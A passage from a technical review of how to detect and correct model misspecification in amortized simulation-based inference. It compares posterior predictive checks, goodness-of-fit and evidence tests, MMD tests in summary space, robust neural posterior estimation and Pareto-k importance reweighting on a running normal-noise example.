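Moran, Blei and Ranganath (2019), in *Holdout Predictive Checks for Bayesian Model Criticism*, attribute such miscalibration to using the same data to fit the model and to judge it. Fitting pulls the replicates towards the real data, so the p-values tend to stay near 0.5 and the check is conservative. Their holdout predictive check compares the posterior predictive distribution with data not used in the fit, and they prove that its p-values are calibrated.

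In the running example, one could fit the model to 50 readings and check the mean of the other 50. The model predicts that the difference between this mean and the posterior mean from the first half will have a standard deviation of 0.199. In case A the actual standard deviation is 0.397, so a two-sided test at the 5% level raises an alarm about a third of the time. The mean becomes informative because it is compared with a prediction made from separate data. The drawback of splitting is that the posterior being tested comes from only 50 readings.

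Some discrepancies don't require held-out data. In this model, the distribution of the sample variance doesn't depend on θ, so fitting θ cannot bring the replicates' variances closer to that of the real data. The p-values for the sample variance are therefore calibrated even when the same 100 readings are used to fit and check the model.

Another repair is to run the check on many simulated datasets and see how unusual the real data's p-value is among the simulated ones. An amortized network makes this fast enough to be practical, but the repair can change what the check tests. When the test statistic is the mean, the p-value falls steadily as x̄ rises, so ranking the p-values is the same as ranking x̄ among means from the prior predictive distribution. The check then tests for unusual parameters, so it raises an alarm in case B, where the model is right and θ happens to be 6.

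The table gives the share of datasets that would raise an alarm in a two-sided test at the 5% level, assuming an exact posterior.

| Check | Correct model, θ from prior | Case A | Case B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, same 100 readings for fit and check | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mean, 50 readings to fit and 50 to check | 5% | 33% | 9% |
| Mean, against the prior predictive distribution | 5% | 5% | 100% |
| Variance, same 100 readings for fit and check | 5% | 100% | 5% |

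The variance check detects case A without raising extra alarms over case B, which is what a user of a deployed predictor would want. Its threshold can also be much stricter than 5%. At p < 0.0001, it would still detect practically every dataset like A and would flag only about one in 10,000 of the others. All this assumes that the analyst thought to check the variance.

Statisticians disagree about whether calibration matters. Gelman (2014), in *Discussion with Sander Greenland on posterior predictive checks*, argues that a lack of calibration is not a problem, because the p-value can be read directly as the probability that replicated data will be more extreme than the observed data. For him, the question is whether the purpose is to reject models at a specified rate or to explore how they misfit. The 1996 paper likewise uses the word "assessment" in preference to "testing" and describes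 a plot of the real value against the replicates as more informative than a p-value. This position is reasonable for a scientist who is revising one model and can look at several plots, but an automatic alarm on a stream of datasets needs a known false-alarm rate, and a check that can never raise an alarm will falsely reassure its users.

### Is the simulator or the network at fault?

With an amortized estimator, the replicates depend on the network as well as the simulator. *An Introduction to Bayesian and Frequentist Simulation-Based Inference with Machine Learning* describes predictive checks as one of the few diagnostics sensitive to a misspecified simulator, but adds that a failure may equally come from inaccurate inference. Suppose the model in the running example is correct, but the network places its posterior 0.5 too high. The replicate means are then centred 3.5 standard deviations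 above the real mean, and the p-value for the mean exceeds 0.999. This failure could lead an analyst to start repairing the simulator when the error is in the network.

The choice of discrepancy can help to separate the two explanations. In this example, an exact posterior almost never fails the mean check, so a failure suggests an error in the network. The variance check is unaffected by network errors, so if it fails, the problem is likely in the simulator. Few scientific models allow the two to be separated this clearly. Posterior SBC applies more generally, because it tests the network near the real data while assuming that the simulator is correct. If the network passes that test and the predictive check still fails, the simulator is the most likely cause.

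Schmitt and colleagues draw a stronger conclusion from the same dependence. They argue that misspecification distorts amortized posteriors, which may still look legitimate, so any diagnostic based on these posteriors is unreliable. They consider predictive checks only an indirect measure of misspecification.

Their experiments confirm that the distortion can be large. In the reaction-time model, they replaced 10% of the responses with contaminants and compared 4,000 draws from the network with 4,000 from MCMC, for 100 datasets per condition. The median kernel-based distance between the two sets of draws was 0.25 without contamination, 0.55 with slow responses and 2.66 with fast guesses. These distances measure how far the posterior moved, not whether a predictive check would have failed.

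The experiment with Gaussian means gives some reason to think that a posterior predictive check can detect misspecification even when the posterior is distorted. When Schmitt and colleagues changed the noise variance, a network with two summary statistics still estimated the posterior mean fairly well, while one with four made larger errors. These errors don't affect a check on the sample variance, because the simulator produces readings with variance 1 at every value of θ, so the replicates cannot reproduce the excess noise however distorted the posterior is. More generally, if a distorted posterior moves the replicates away from the real data, the data fail the check, and the user is right to distrust the output even though the cause remains unclear.

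The objection is more serious when a distorted posterior makes a check pass. If a network returns the prior, its replicate means are scattered over the whole prior predictive distribution, and almost any real mean looks ordinary among them. The same could happen with the very wide posteriors that Kelly and colleagues obtained on time series with an unmodelled drift. A check may also miss a distortion in parameters that barely affect the chosen discrepancy. So the objection is a good reason not to treat a pass as evidence that the posterior is accurate, but a weaker reason to ignore a failure.

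### Tests that do not use the network's posterior

One can avoid the dependence on the network by asking whether any parameter value could have produced the real data. Tomaselli, Ventura and Wasserman (2025), in *Robust Simulation Based Inference*, do this with a goodness-of-fit test. They define T(x) as the smallest distance between the distribution of the readings in x and the model's distribution at any θ. They then simulate datasets x_θ at many parameter values and compute

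p = max over θ of P( T(x_θ) ≥ T(x) )

The model passes if T(x) would be unremarkable under at least one parameter value. Each simulated dataset gets its own best fit, as the real one does, so using the data twice does not bias the comparison.

Their experiment assumes the running example's likelihood, N(θ, 1). With the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into another, the test rejected none of 50 datasets from N(5, 1) at the 5% level. It rejected all 50 from a distorted normal distribution and all 50 from a heavy-tailed t distribution with three degrees of freedom. The t distribution has variance 3, so it resembles case A. With the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, the test rejected 3 of the datasets from N(5, 1), all 50 from the distorted normal and 42 from the t distribution. The choice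 of distance therefore matters here, as the choice of discrepancy does in a predictive check, although comparing whole distributions requires less foresight than choosing to check the variance.

The test uses no prior, so a dataset like B passes as long as the simulated parameter values extend to 6. But these values must cover the parameter space, and Tomaselli and colleagues warn that the computation required grows exponentially with the dimension of that space. Their paper also covers only independent, identically distributed readings.

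Chatha, Bu and Zelner (2026), in *Simulation-based Criticism of Complex Biological Models with Neural Evidence Estimation*, keep the prior and dispense with the search over parameters. They train a normalizing flow, a network that can compute probability densities, on simulated datasets alone. It estimates p(x), the prior predictive density, which Bayesians also call the evidence. The p-value is the share of M new simulated datasets whose estimated density is lower than that of the real data:

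p = (1/M) × (number of simulated xᵢ with p̂(xᵢ) < p̂(x))

This test doesn't use a posterior, so a failure of parameter estimation can't be mistaken for a failure of the model. The analyst also doesn't have to choose a discrepancy, because the density describes the whole dataset. In the running example, the same test with the exact density would flag nearly every dataset like A at the 5% level. It would also flag about 76% of datasets like B, because p(x) includes the prior.

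Chatha and colleagues tested the method on epidemics in a population of 100, observed at ten time points. They simulated 1,000 datasets from a standard model in which people are susceptible, then infected, then recovered, and applied the test to that model and four alternatives. They trained each flow on 2,000 simulations. The table shows how often the test rejected each model at the 5% level, after a correction for testing five models at once.

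| Candidate model | Rejected |
|---|---|
| Standard model (true) | 3.6% |
| Infection risk independent of the number infected | 42.0% |
| No recovery | 41.9% |
| Delay before people become infectious | 35.1% |
| Recovered people can become susceptible again | 3.7% |

The false-alarm rate was acceptable, but the test failed to reject each wrong model more than half the time. Chatha and colleagues attribute this partly to datasets on which the models could not be told apart, such as those with no outbreak. The last alternative is almost the same as the true model when immunity fades slowly, so its low rejection rate is not necessarily a failure of the test.

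They also computed the average squared error of posterior predictions. The model with constant infection risk had the lowest error in 90% of trials and the model without recovery had the lowest in the other 10%, so choosing by lowest error would never have selected the true model. They present this as a pitfall of relying on predictive checks alone. The criticism applies to ranking models by squared error, which favours models whose predictions vary little. A posterior predictive p-value checks whether the real data fall within the spread of the replicates, so a model with too little spread could fail it.

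Their real example was the 1971 influenza epidemic on the island of Tristan da Cunha, where 273 of 284 inhabitants fell ill and 92 of them fell ill twice. One of the seven models they compared made reinfection impossible. The test did not reject this model at the 5% level, with a p-value of 0.0425 before correction for seven tests and 0.149 after. The flow had received only the number of cases over time, averaged over three-day windows to reduce 59 values to 20, so it had no record of who had been ill before. A check on the number of people infected twice would have ruled the model out. Even when a test uses the whole dataset, someone still has to choose what goes into that dataset. Density estimation also becomes harder as the number of values grows, which is why the averaging was necessary.

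A third approach is to list the ways in which the simulator might be wrong and train a network to look for all of them. Anau Montel, Alvey and Weniger (2024), in *Tests for model misspecification in simulation-based inference*, add distortions to simulated data, such as a bump of random height at a given position. For each distortion i, a network learns to estimate a statistic that compares the original simulator with the distorted one:

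tᵢ(x) = −2 log [ p(x | original) / p(x | distortion i) ]

A large value means that the real data look more like the distorted simulations. Each of these localized tests is sensitive to one kind of error. Adding their statistics gives an aggregated test, which can detect many small errors that no single test would find. If the noise is Gaussian and each distortion affects one reading, the sum is equivalent to a χ² statistic under certain conditions. In case A, that statistic would be near 400, while the model implies about 100.

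With hundreds of tests, some will give small p-values by chance. Anau Montel and colleagues therefore generate many datasets from the undistorted simulator, run every test on each, and keep each dataset's smallest p-value. The global p-value is the share of these minima that are at least as small as the real dataset's smallest p-value. This accounts for correlations between the tests, which a correction assuming independence would ignore.

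Their demonstration used a noisy wave measured at 100 points, with distortions 5, 21 or 61 points wide. This gave 300 localized tests and three aggregated ones, all combined into one global p-value. When the data contained a single distortion 21 points wide, the smallest localized p-value corresponded to the correct width and position. When there were many small distortions, the aggregated test for the same width gave the clearest signal. Besides detecting that the simulator fails, these tests show where it fails, which the goodness-of-fit and evidence tests do not show directly.

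They also applied the method to GW150914, the first gravitational wave LIGO detected. They tested 102 time steps from one detector for independent errors and for errors spanning 11 steps. The global p-values were a few tenths, so they found no sign of a wrong model. For this test they simulated the comparison data from posterior draws. They expect this to slightly overstate any distortion that resembles a change in the parameters, and generally recommend drawing from the prior or a truncated version of it. The result covers only the two kinds of distortion they simulated. Adding more kinds enlarges the network's output and makes training require more computation, so someone still has to anticipate roughly what might be wrong.

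## Tests for data unlike the simulations, made in the network's summary space

Researchers can use the summary network of an amortized estimator to test real data without listing possible errors in advance. The inference network receives only the summary vector, so it must extrapolate when the vector for a real dataset lies far from those for simulated datasets, and its posterior may be wrong. Comparing the vectors takes almost no time and requires neither a posterior nor an explicit likelihood. Kühmichel and colleagues include tools for this in their software library and note that any outlier score can serve as a proxy for extrapolation error.

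An analyst who has designed the summaries by hand can check them before training any network. Deistler and colleagues suggest plotting a histogram of each summary over the simulated datasets and checking that the value from the real data falls within the simulated range. They warn that this may miss higher-order discrepancies. For example, a height of 1.9 metres and a weight of 50 kilograms are each unremarkable, but they rarely occur together.

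### Distance from the simulated summaries

The Mahalanobis distance takes such correlations into account. Li, Vehtari and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Bayesian Workflow*, recommend it as the first check on every real dataset. If s is the dataset's summary vector, and m and Σ are the mean and covariance matrix of the summaries of simulated datasets, the distance is

D(x) = √[ (s − m)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (s − m) ]

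With a single summary, the distance is the number of standard deviations between s and the simulated average. Li and colleagues compute this distance for 10,000 simulated datasets, take the 95th percentile as the cut-off, and flag any real dataset whose distance exceeds the cut-off. The test therefore flags about 5% of datasets that come from the assumed model. Li and colleagues accept this false alarm rate because flagged datasets only move on to slower methods that use the likelihood.

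They applied the test to four models:

| Model | Test datasets | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Regression for yes-or-no outcomes | 10,000 simulated from the assumed model | 481 (4.8%) |
| Distribution of extreme values | 1,000 simulated with a prior twice as wide | 477 (47.7%) |
| Perception in mice | 8,526 real | 1,313 (15.4%) |
| Drift-diffusion model of human decisions | 15,000 real | 1,502 (10.0%) |

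In the second row, only the prior was wrong, as in case B, yet the test flagged nearly half the datasets. For the real data, the flagged shares exceed the 5% expected by chance, so the mice and the human participants produced some data unlike the simulations. The shares don't show whether the priors or the simulators were responsible.

To check whether the test rejected inaccurate posteriors, Li and colleagues compared the network's posteriors with those from long MCMC runs, on up to 100 datasets per group. The rejected posteriors were markedly worse than the accepted ones, except in the first model, where even the rejected ones were good. Those datasets came from the assumed model, so the network had been trained on similar ones. Distance and error were positively correlated when some of the data were unlike the simulations. But some datasets at a small distance still had poor posteriors,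 and Li and colleagues conclude that passing the test can't guarantee accuracy.

A dataset unlike the simulations might still pass because the distance treats the simulated summaries as a single ellipsoidal cloud. If they formed a ring, a real dataset whose summary fell at the centre would have a distance of zero, even though no simulated summary was near it.

### Shaping the summaries during training

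The method of Schmitt and colleagues avoids this problem by training the network to give the summaries a known shape. They add a second term to the usual loss:

L = E[ −log q(θ | h(x)) ] + γ · MMD²( h(x), N(0, I) ), with θ and x drawn from the assumed model

Here h(x) is the summary vector. The first term rewards an accurate posterior, and the second penalises departures from a standard multivariate normal distribution in the summaries of simulated data. The constant γ sets the balance between them. In principle the two terms don't conflict, because a network can reshape its summaries without losing information. Schmitt and colleagues say that the extra term may make training harder, but in their experiments the posteriors remained accurate when the model was correct.

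MMD, the maximum mean discrepancy, measures how different two distributions are, using only samples from them. It relies on a kernel κ, a function that is large when two vectors are close and near zero when they are far apart. For distributions P and Q,

MMD²(P, Q) = E[ κ(z, z′) ] + E[ κ(w, w′) ] − 2 E[ κ(z, w) ]

where z and z′ are independent draws from P, and w and w′ are independent draws from Q. The first two terms give the average similarity within each distribution and the last gives the similarity between them. If P and Q are the same, the terms cancel. With suitable kernels, including the sums of Gaussian kernels that Schmitt and colleagues use, the result is zero only in that case.

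After training, the test runs as follows:

1. Simulate M new datasets from the assumed model and compute their summaries.
2. Compute the summaries of the N real datasets.
3. Estimate the MMD between the two sets.
4. Repeat the comparison many times with N simulated datasets in place of the real ones, to find out how large the MMD gets by chance.
5. Raise an alarm if the real value exceeds the 1 − α quantile of these chance values.

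The user chooses the false-alarm rate α. A larger α increases the test's power, which is the probability of detecting a wrong model. Power also depends on N and is generally low when N is very small.

The test works with a single real dataset. In that case E[κ(z, z′)] is a constant, because the real summary can only be compared with itself, and E[κ(w, w′)] involves only simulations. The result then depends only on how similar the real summary is, on average, to the simulated ones.

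With many datasets, the test compares whole populations, which makes it more sensitive but can also lead it to flag harmless differences. For example, it would flag a population whose parameters vary much less than the prior allows, even though the exact posterior is reliable for that population.

### What the test detected

Schmitt and colleagues tried the test on several scientific models. One simulates cancer cells and the connective-tissue cells around them, and describes each sample with four hand-made summaries: two cell counts and two distances between the cell types. They added a small network to turn these into normally distributed values. The model leaves out necrosis, the death of cells in a tumour's core, but the test data included it. The discrepancy rose with the necrosis rate. At a rate of 0.75, the MMD values for affected and unaffected tissue did not overlap, so the test's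 power was essentially 1.

In the reaction-time experiment with 10% contaminants, they compared the MMD in summary space with the network's median distance from the MCMC posterior.

| Contamination | Posterior error | MMD in summary space |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.25 | 0.45 |
| Slow responses | 0.55 | 1.18 |
| Fast and slow responses | 1.90 | 2.33 |
| Fast guesses | 2.66 | 2.68 |

The two columns rise together, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the discrepancy can stand in for the posterior error, which users normally can't measure. But the evidence covers only four conditions, and each MMD value describes 100 datasets together, so it doesn't show that the discrepancy ranks individual datasets by error.

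In an experiment with handwritten digits, the size of the discrepancy was a poor guide to the size of the error, even though every shift raised both. Schmitt and colleagues used a generative network that draws digits as the simulator, and inferred 20 style parameters from each image. They trained on the digits 0 to 4 and tested on 5 to 9. The discrepancy rose from 0.02 to between 3.5 and 5.7, and the error in the style parameters rose from 0.11 to between 0.74 and 0.99, so the test correctly raised an alarm. But the digit 9 had both the largest discrepancy and the smallest error of the five new digits. In a variant where the network also received the digit's label, familiar digits in extreme styles produced a discrepancy of 0.17 and an error of 0.90, while the digit 9 produced a discrepancy of 2.47 and an error of 0.69.

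The most realistic experiment used a model of the early COVID-19 epidemic in Germany, with 192 learned summaries. Schmitt and colleagues simulated data from three simplified versions of the model and measured how often the test detected the difference at α = 0.05.

| Missing from the process behind the data | Power, one time series | Power, five time series |
|---|---|---|
| Public-health interventions | 0.998 | ≈ 1 |
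| Model of how cases are observed | 0.789 | ≈ 1 |
| Compartment for carriers | 0.631 | ≈ 1 |

Five series were enough to detect all three gaps almost every time. But there was only one series from the actual epidemic, the reported cases from 1 March to 21 April 2020. It passed the test easily, and Schmitt and colleagues conclude that the model is well specified for that period. That conclusion is too strong, because with a single series the test would miss a gap as large as the missing carrier compartment 37% of the time, and nobody knows how easily it would detect the model's real shortcomings.

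### Two summaries or four

The number of summaries the network has matters a great deal. Schmitt and colleagues studied this with the two-dimensional version of the running example, which has two unknown means. Two summaries are enough for the inference, since the two averages contain all the information about the means. They trained one network with two summaries and another with four, then changed the prior or the noise variance, or replaced some readings with draws from a skewed distribution.

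| | Two summaries | Four summaries |
|---|---|---|
| Changed prior | Detected | Detected |
| Changed noise variance or replaced readings | Missed | Detected |
| Posterior error after a change in the noise | Small | Larger |

In the assumed model, the scatter of the readings carries no information about the means, so a network limited to two summaries discards it. A network with four summaries can also encode features that change with the noise. These features make the shift detectable, but they also give the inference network input values that did not occur in training.

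Schmitt and colleagues see a possible trade-off in the number of summaries. They suggest many for users who most want to detect a wrong model, and few for those who want the posterior to stay stable. They judge stability by the distance between the network's posterior mean and the exact posterior mean of the assumed model, without comparing either to the true parameter. In case A, the network with two summaries would therefore have almost no error by this measure, although it reproduces the wrong model's overconfidence and its summaries do not reveal the problem.

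The network with four summaries gives its user an alarm in case A, but its estimate may well be less accurate. The average reading is still a good estimate of θ when the noise is larger, so departing from it is likely to make the estimate worse. One could get both the alarm and the accuracy by computing extra summaries that only the test uses. In the running example, one would estimate θ from the average and test the average together with the sample variance.

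The next table shows how often a Mahalanobis test with a 5% false-alarm rate would flag a dataset of 100 readings, depending on the summaries it uses. The table includes the quiet instrument, whose noise variance is 0.25.

| | Correct model | Case A | Case B | Quiet instrument |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test on the mean | 5% | 5.3% | 100% | 4.9% |
| Test on the mean and variance | 5% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
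| Coverage of exact 90% intervals | 90% | 59% | 84% | 99.9% |

The test on the mean is almost useless for case A, where the variance of the average reading across datasets is only 3% larger than the model implies. Pooling datasets would hardly help, since even the best test would need about 14,000 of them to detect a difference this small 80% of the time. In case B, the test always raises an alarm, although the exact posterior is only slightly overconfident.

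Adding the variance lets the test detect case A, but the test still flags case B and now flags the quiet instrument too. The distance also doesn't show whether the noise variance is above or below the assumed value. Noise variances of 0.25 and 1.75 are equally far from the assumed value of 1, but the intervals cover 99.9% at 0.25 and 79% at 1.75.

A test on the variance alone would flag case A but not case B, like the predictive check on the same quantity. In general, training learned summaries for inference preserves features that carry information about θ, which reveal unusual parameters. But a wrong simulator often shows up in features that carry no information about θ, and the training does nothing to preserve those.

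Tests in the summary space can miss some errors no matter how much data is available. Schmitt and colleagues give an example with two readings that the model assumes each have variance 2, when one actually has variance 1 and the other 3. If the summary is the average of the readings, it has exactly the distribution the model predicts. A difference between real and simulated summaries implies a difference in the data, but the reverse does not hold. *Mitigating Model Misspecification in Simulation-Based Inference for Galaxy Clustering* (2025) also notes that whether misspecification can be detected may depend entirely on the choice of summary.

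Huang, Bharti and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Robust Statistics for Simulation-based Inference under Model Misspecification*, make this dependence part of the definition. For them, what is well specified or misspecified is the model together with its summaries. A normal model of skewed data is misspecified if the summaries include the skewness, but may be well specified if they are the mean and variance. They therefore use the MMD for the opposite purpose. Their loss penalises summaries that differ between the real and simulated data, so that the network learns to leave out features that the simulator can't reproduce. (Taken to the extreme, the penalty would make the summary a constant and the posterior would equal the prior, so it needs balancing against the usual loss.)

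This can prevent poor estimates when the omitted feature would have misled the network. In the Ricker model from ecology, the ordinary network's posterior fell outside the range of the prior, while the posterior from Huang and colleagues' network lay close to the true parameter. But the penalty also removes the evidence that a summary-space test relies on. In case A it would favour a summary that ignores the variance, and the data would then pass the test with coverage still at 59%. Huang and colleagues regard the two methods as complementary and suggest applying theirs after the test of Schmitt and colleagues has detected a problem.

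### A misspecification probability for each summary

A large distance shows that a dataset is unusual, but not which feature makes it unusual. In *Robust Neural Posterior Estimation and Statistical Model Criticism*, Ward, Cannon and colleagues estimate a separate probability of misspecification for each summary. They mostly use hand-made summaries, because scientists often can't interpret learned ones.

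Their method, robust neural posterior estimation, assumes that each observed summary yⱼ is a distorted version of a value xⱼ that the simulator could have produced. After scaling every summary to have variance 1 across the simulations, they give the distortion one of two forms, each with prior probability ½:

- a narrow "spike", yⱼ ~ N(xⱼ, 0.01²), if the summary is well specified
- a wide "slab", yⱼ ~ Cauchy(xⱼ, 0.25), if it is misspecified

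The Cauchy distribution puts half its probability within 0.25 of the centre but has very long tails, so it allows for both slight and drastic errors. The procedure is:

1. Train an ordinary posterior network q(θ | x) on simulated pairs.
2. Train a second network q(x) to estimate the density of the simulated summaries.
3. Given the real summaries y, use MCMC to draw plausible undistorted values x̃, along with a choice of spike or slab for each summary.
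4. Pass every x̃ to the posterior network and pool the resulting draws of θ.

A summary's misspecification probability is the share of MCMC draws that assign it to the slab. A value above the prior probability of ½ is evidence that the simulator is misspecified for that summary. This probability depends on q(x) and not on the posterior network, so it avoids an ambiguity of posterior predictive checks, which can fail because of either a faulty simulator or faulty inference.

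One of their tests is close to case A. The model assumes a noise variance of 1, the data have a variance of 2, and the summaries are the mean and variance of 100 readings. The method gave the variance a misspecification probability of 0.94 and the mean 0.43. In a test with an epidemic model, they moved 5% of each weekend's reported infections to the following Monday. The method singled out the correlation between successive days, which would point an analyst towards the reporting delay. In the cell model with necrosis, it singled out the number of cancer cells.

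The method was less informative in a test that added independent normal noise to all ten outputs of a linear model, because the pattern of errors did not distinguish one output from another. When a simulator can match either of two summaries but not both, the method shows that they conflict but not which one is wrong.

Ward and colleagues measured accuracy against the true parameters, so their results are direct evidence about overconfidence. Across 1,000 datasets for each task, the robust posteriors had more conservative coverage than ordinary ones and tended to give the true parameters a higher density. In the epidemic example the robust posterior was much narrower than the ordinary one, so the improvement did not always come from wider posteriors. The main drawback is speed, because each dataset needs its own MCMC run, which Schmitt and colleagues say contradicts the purpose of amortization.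 Ward and colleagues also tested a faster variant that adds the distortions to the training data. It performed almost as well but doesn't give a probability for each summary.

In the running example, suppose the summaries are the mean and variance and both networks are exact. In case A, the error model assigns the variance to the slab almost with certainty. The mean looks ordinary, but its slab probability only falls to between 45% and 48%, because the model assumes that a small distortion is always plausible under the slab. The remaining uncertainty about whether the mean is distorted widens the posterior, and the coverage of the 90% intervals rises from 59% to about 97%.

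In case B the same assumption cuts coverage from 84% to practically zero. The average reading is 6, which could come from either a parameter six standard deviations from the prior's centre or a large distortion of the mean. The distortion is far more probable because the Cauchy distribution has such long tails. The method therefore replaces the 6 with values scattered around 0.4, and the 90% interval runs from about −1.3 to 2.1. This is the right conclusion if the analyst trusts the prior more than the instrument, but if the instrument is sound and the prior was a rough guess, the repair has made a nearly harmless shift very harmful.

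### Minimum-distance summaries

A more recent method looks for a summary that suits most of the readings and leaves the trained posterior network unchanged. Khoo, Prangle and colleagues (2026), in *Minimum Distance Summaries for Robust Neural Posterior Estimation*, consider datasets of many independent readings, some of which may be corrupt. They train an additional network, the decoder, to predict the distribution of a single reading from the summary s of its dataset. For a real dataset they then search for the summary whose predicted readings are closest to the actual ones:

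s* = the value of s that minimises MMD²( p(reading | s), actual readings )

The posterior network receives s* instead of the original summary. The search is quick because the decoder only has to predict the averages of 512 fixed functions of a reading, and the distance between two such sets of averages approximates the MMD.

If θ is 0 in the running example and a tenth of the readings are recording errors with the value 8, the average rises to about 0.8, eight posterior standard deviations from the truth. But the kernel gives readings that far from the rest almost no weight, so s* stays near 0. Khoo and colleagues prove that, under stated conditions, a very small amount of contamination can change the posterior only in proportion to its amount, no matter how extreme the outliers are.

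Adaptation is unnecessary when the model is right, so they run a test first. It measures the MMD between the actual readings and those the decoder predicts from the original summary, and compares the result with the 95th percentile for simulated datasets. Unlike the tests above, it checks whether the readings fit their own summary, not whether the summary is common. In case A, the decoder would predict readings with a variance of about 1 around the observed average, but the actual readings have a variance of 4. With a kernel of the width that Khoo and colleagues normally use, the squared MMD would be about 0.09, compared with roughly 0.003 from chance alone, so the test would raise an alarm even if the summary were only the mean. In case B, an accurate decoder would predict readings around 6 with a variance of 1, which matches the data, so the test would raise no alarm.

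The test would thus separate the harmful shift from the nearly harmless one, but this depends on the decoder, which was trained only on simulations and must extrapolate at 6, as the posterior network does.

The repair is much less suited to case A than the test is. The new summary is still an average-like value, and the posterior network still gives the posterior the width that is right for a noise variance of 1. Because s* is a less precise estimate than the plain average when the noise is normal, coverage would fall from 59% to about 45% with the same kernel. The method protects against a minority of bad readings, but in case A every reading is equally noisy.

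Khoo and colleagues mostly tested the kind of contamination their theory covers. With two-dimensional normal data, the adapted summaries generally gave more accurate posteriors than the competing methods, but were less reliable when a large share of the readings were outliers. The test also missed outliers close to the good readings, so the error grew as the outliers moved away, then dropped suddenly once they were far enough to trigger the adaptation. A harder problem was to infer a protein's shape from sets of 100 noisy electron-microscope images, each with 1,024 pixels. Replacing some of these images with pure noise harmed the ordinary network far more than the adapted one.

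On the epidemic model with weekend reporting delays, the method improved on the ordinary network but did not match the fast variant by Ward and colleagues, which accounts for errors in the summaries during training. The method's advantage also shrank in a simple normal model as the number of values in each reading grew from 2 to 100. Khoo and colleagues expect that users may need to choose or learn a special kernel for complex data.

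## Checks and repairs that need a likelihood or extra real data

A test that flags unusual datasets cannot show whether the network's posterior for a flagged dataset is wrong. If the model has an explicit likelihood, an analyst can use it to check the posterior and often correct it at the same time. Li and colleagues do this for every dataset that fails the Mahalanobis test at the start of their workflow.

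### Importance weights and Pareto k

The network supplies draws θ₁, …, θ_S from q(θ | x), and each draw receives the weight

w_s = p(x | θ_s) p(θ_s) / q(θ_s | x)

By Bayes' rule, the numerator is the exact posterior density multiplied by p(x). The weight is therefore large where the network gives a parameter value too little probability and small where it gives too much. If the network is exact, every weight equals p(x). Importance sampling uses these weights to correct an inexact network, and the weighted averages of the draws approach the averages under the exact posterior as S grows. Dividing by the sum of the weights cancels p(x), so its value isn't needed.

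The number of draws needed depends on the largest weights. A posterior that is too narrow rarely produces draws in the tails of the exact posterior, and the few that land there get very large weights and dominate the average. *Pareto Smoothed Importance Sampling* (Vehtari, Gelman and Gabry, 2015) fits a generalized Pareto distribution, a standard model for the tails of other distributions, to the largest weights (134 out of 2,000 draws, for example). It then replaces those weights with the values expected under the fitted distribution, capped at the largest raw weight. This makes the averages more stable.

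The fitted shape parameter k measures how heavy the tail is, since the weights have finite moments only up to order 1/k. If k is below ½, the weights have finite variance and the error of a weighted average shrinks at the usual rate. If k is between ½ and 1, only their mean is finite. Vehtari and colleagues found that smoothed weights remain useful until k reaches about 0.7, above which convergence is too slow to be practical.

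k also measures how far the approximation is from the exact posterior. Yao, Vehtari and colleagues (2018), in *Yes, but Did It Work?*, show that it marks the point at which the Rényi divergence, a family of measures that includes the KL divergence, becomes infinite. They tested the threshold on a logistic regression by making the predictors more and more correlated, which made the posterior harder to approximate. The gap in predictive score between the approximate and exact posteriors rose sharply near k = 0.7.

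In the running example, if the network centres its posterior correctly but reports r times the correct standard deviation, then k = 1 − r². A standard deviation that is 20% too small gives a k of 0.36, and one that is 45% too small gives 0.70. A posterior that is too wide gives a negative k and passes easily, because its draws cover the whole exact posterior. The network that reports half the correct standard deviation has a k of 0.75 and should fail, but an estimate of k from 2,000 draws has a standard error of about 0.15, so this network would pass on many datasets. That does little harm, because the analyst then uses the reweighted draws instead of the network's own. A low k shows that the corrected posterior is usable, but the original may still be inaccurate.

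The weights carry no information about regions that no draw reaches. Yao and colleagues give the example of a posterior with 80% of its probability near 0 and 20% near 3. An approximation that covers only one peak has constant weights there, so k is 0. Li and colleagues expect networks trained on simulated pairs to err towards posteriors that are too wide, because the training loss is large when the network gives the true parameter little density. This is somewhat reassuring, but only for data like the simulations.

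### From reweighting to MCMC

Li and colleagues take 2,000 draws for each flagged dataset and accept the reweighted draws if k is at most 0.7. Otherwise they run 2,048 short MCMC chains in parallel, starting from the network's draws. The chains form 16 groups of 128, and all chains in a group share one starting point. After 200 warm-up steps, each chain contributes a single draw. They accept these draws if the groups agree closely, because groups that still differ still depend on their starting points.

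| Model | Accepted at once | Accepted after reweighting | Accepted after MCMC | Workflow, minutes | MCMC for every dataset, minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution of extreme values | 523 of 1,000 | 357 of 477 | 87 of 120 | 15 | 85 |
| Regression for yes-or-no outcomes | 9,519 of 10,000 | 425 of 481 | 56 of 56 | 5 | 688 |
| Perception in mice | 7,213 of 8,526 | 1,215 of 1,313 | 69 of 98 | 37 | 2,217 |
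| Drift-diffusion model of human decisions | 13,498 of 15,000 | 827 of 1,502 | 554 of 675 | 659 | 11,594 |

The workflow was about 5 to 120 times as fast as running MCMC on every dataset, including the time to train the networks. Over all four models, it took half a day instead of ten days. A few datasets remained unresolved and would need longer MCMC runs.

Reweighting was enough for 93% of the flagged mouse datasets but only 55% of the flagged human ones, and MCMC on the remaining human datasets took 526 of that model's 659 minutes. In a sample of 20 datasets that had reached the MCMC stage, chains for the extreme-value and decision models converged in fewer steps when started from the network's rejected draws than from random ones, but the other two models showed no clear benefit.

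The weak point is the first column, where datasets pass the Mahalanobis test and get no weights, even though some of them had poor posteriors. Li and colleagues suggest reweighting every dataset when accuracy matters most. At the speed they recorded for the flagged datasets, reweighting the other 7,213 mouse datasets would take about 22 minutes.

### A perfect network passes in case A

In case A, where the instrument is noisier than the model assumes, the likelihood of the 100 readings splits into two factors:

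p(x | θ) ∝ exp( −½ Σ(xᵢ − x̄)² ) × exp( −50 (x̄ − θ)² )

Only the second factor involves θ. The excess noise appears in the first, where the sum of squares is near 400 instead of the about 100 expected under the assumed model. This lowers the logarithm of every weight by the same amount, roughly 150, so it doesn't affect k, which depends only on the weights' relative sizes. A network that reproduces the assumed model's posterior therefore has equal weights and passes the check, but its coverage is still 59%. MCMC would give the same coverage.

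The workflow can thus override a correct warning that the model is misspecified. If the summaries include the variance, the Mahalanobis test flags almost every dataset like A, and the next step accepts it. The acceptance is correct about the computation, which is what Li and colleagues set out to guarantee, but a user who sees only the final result misses the evidence that the model is wrong. The workflow also accepted most of the flagged mouse and human datasets in their real data, and those acceptances give no reason to think that the models describe mice or people well.

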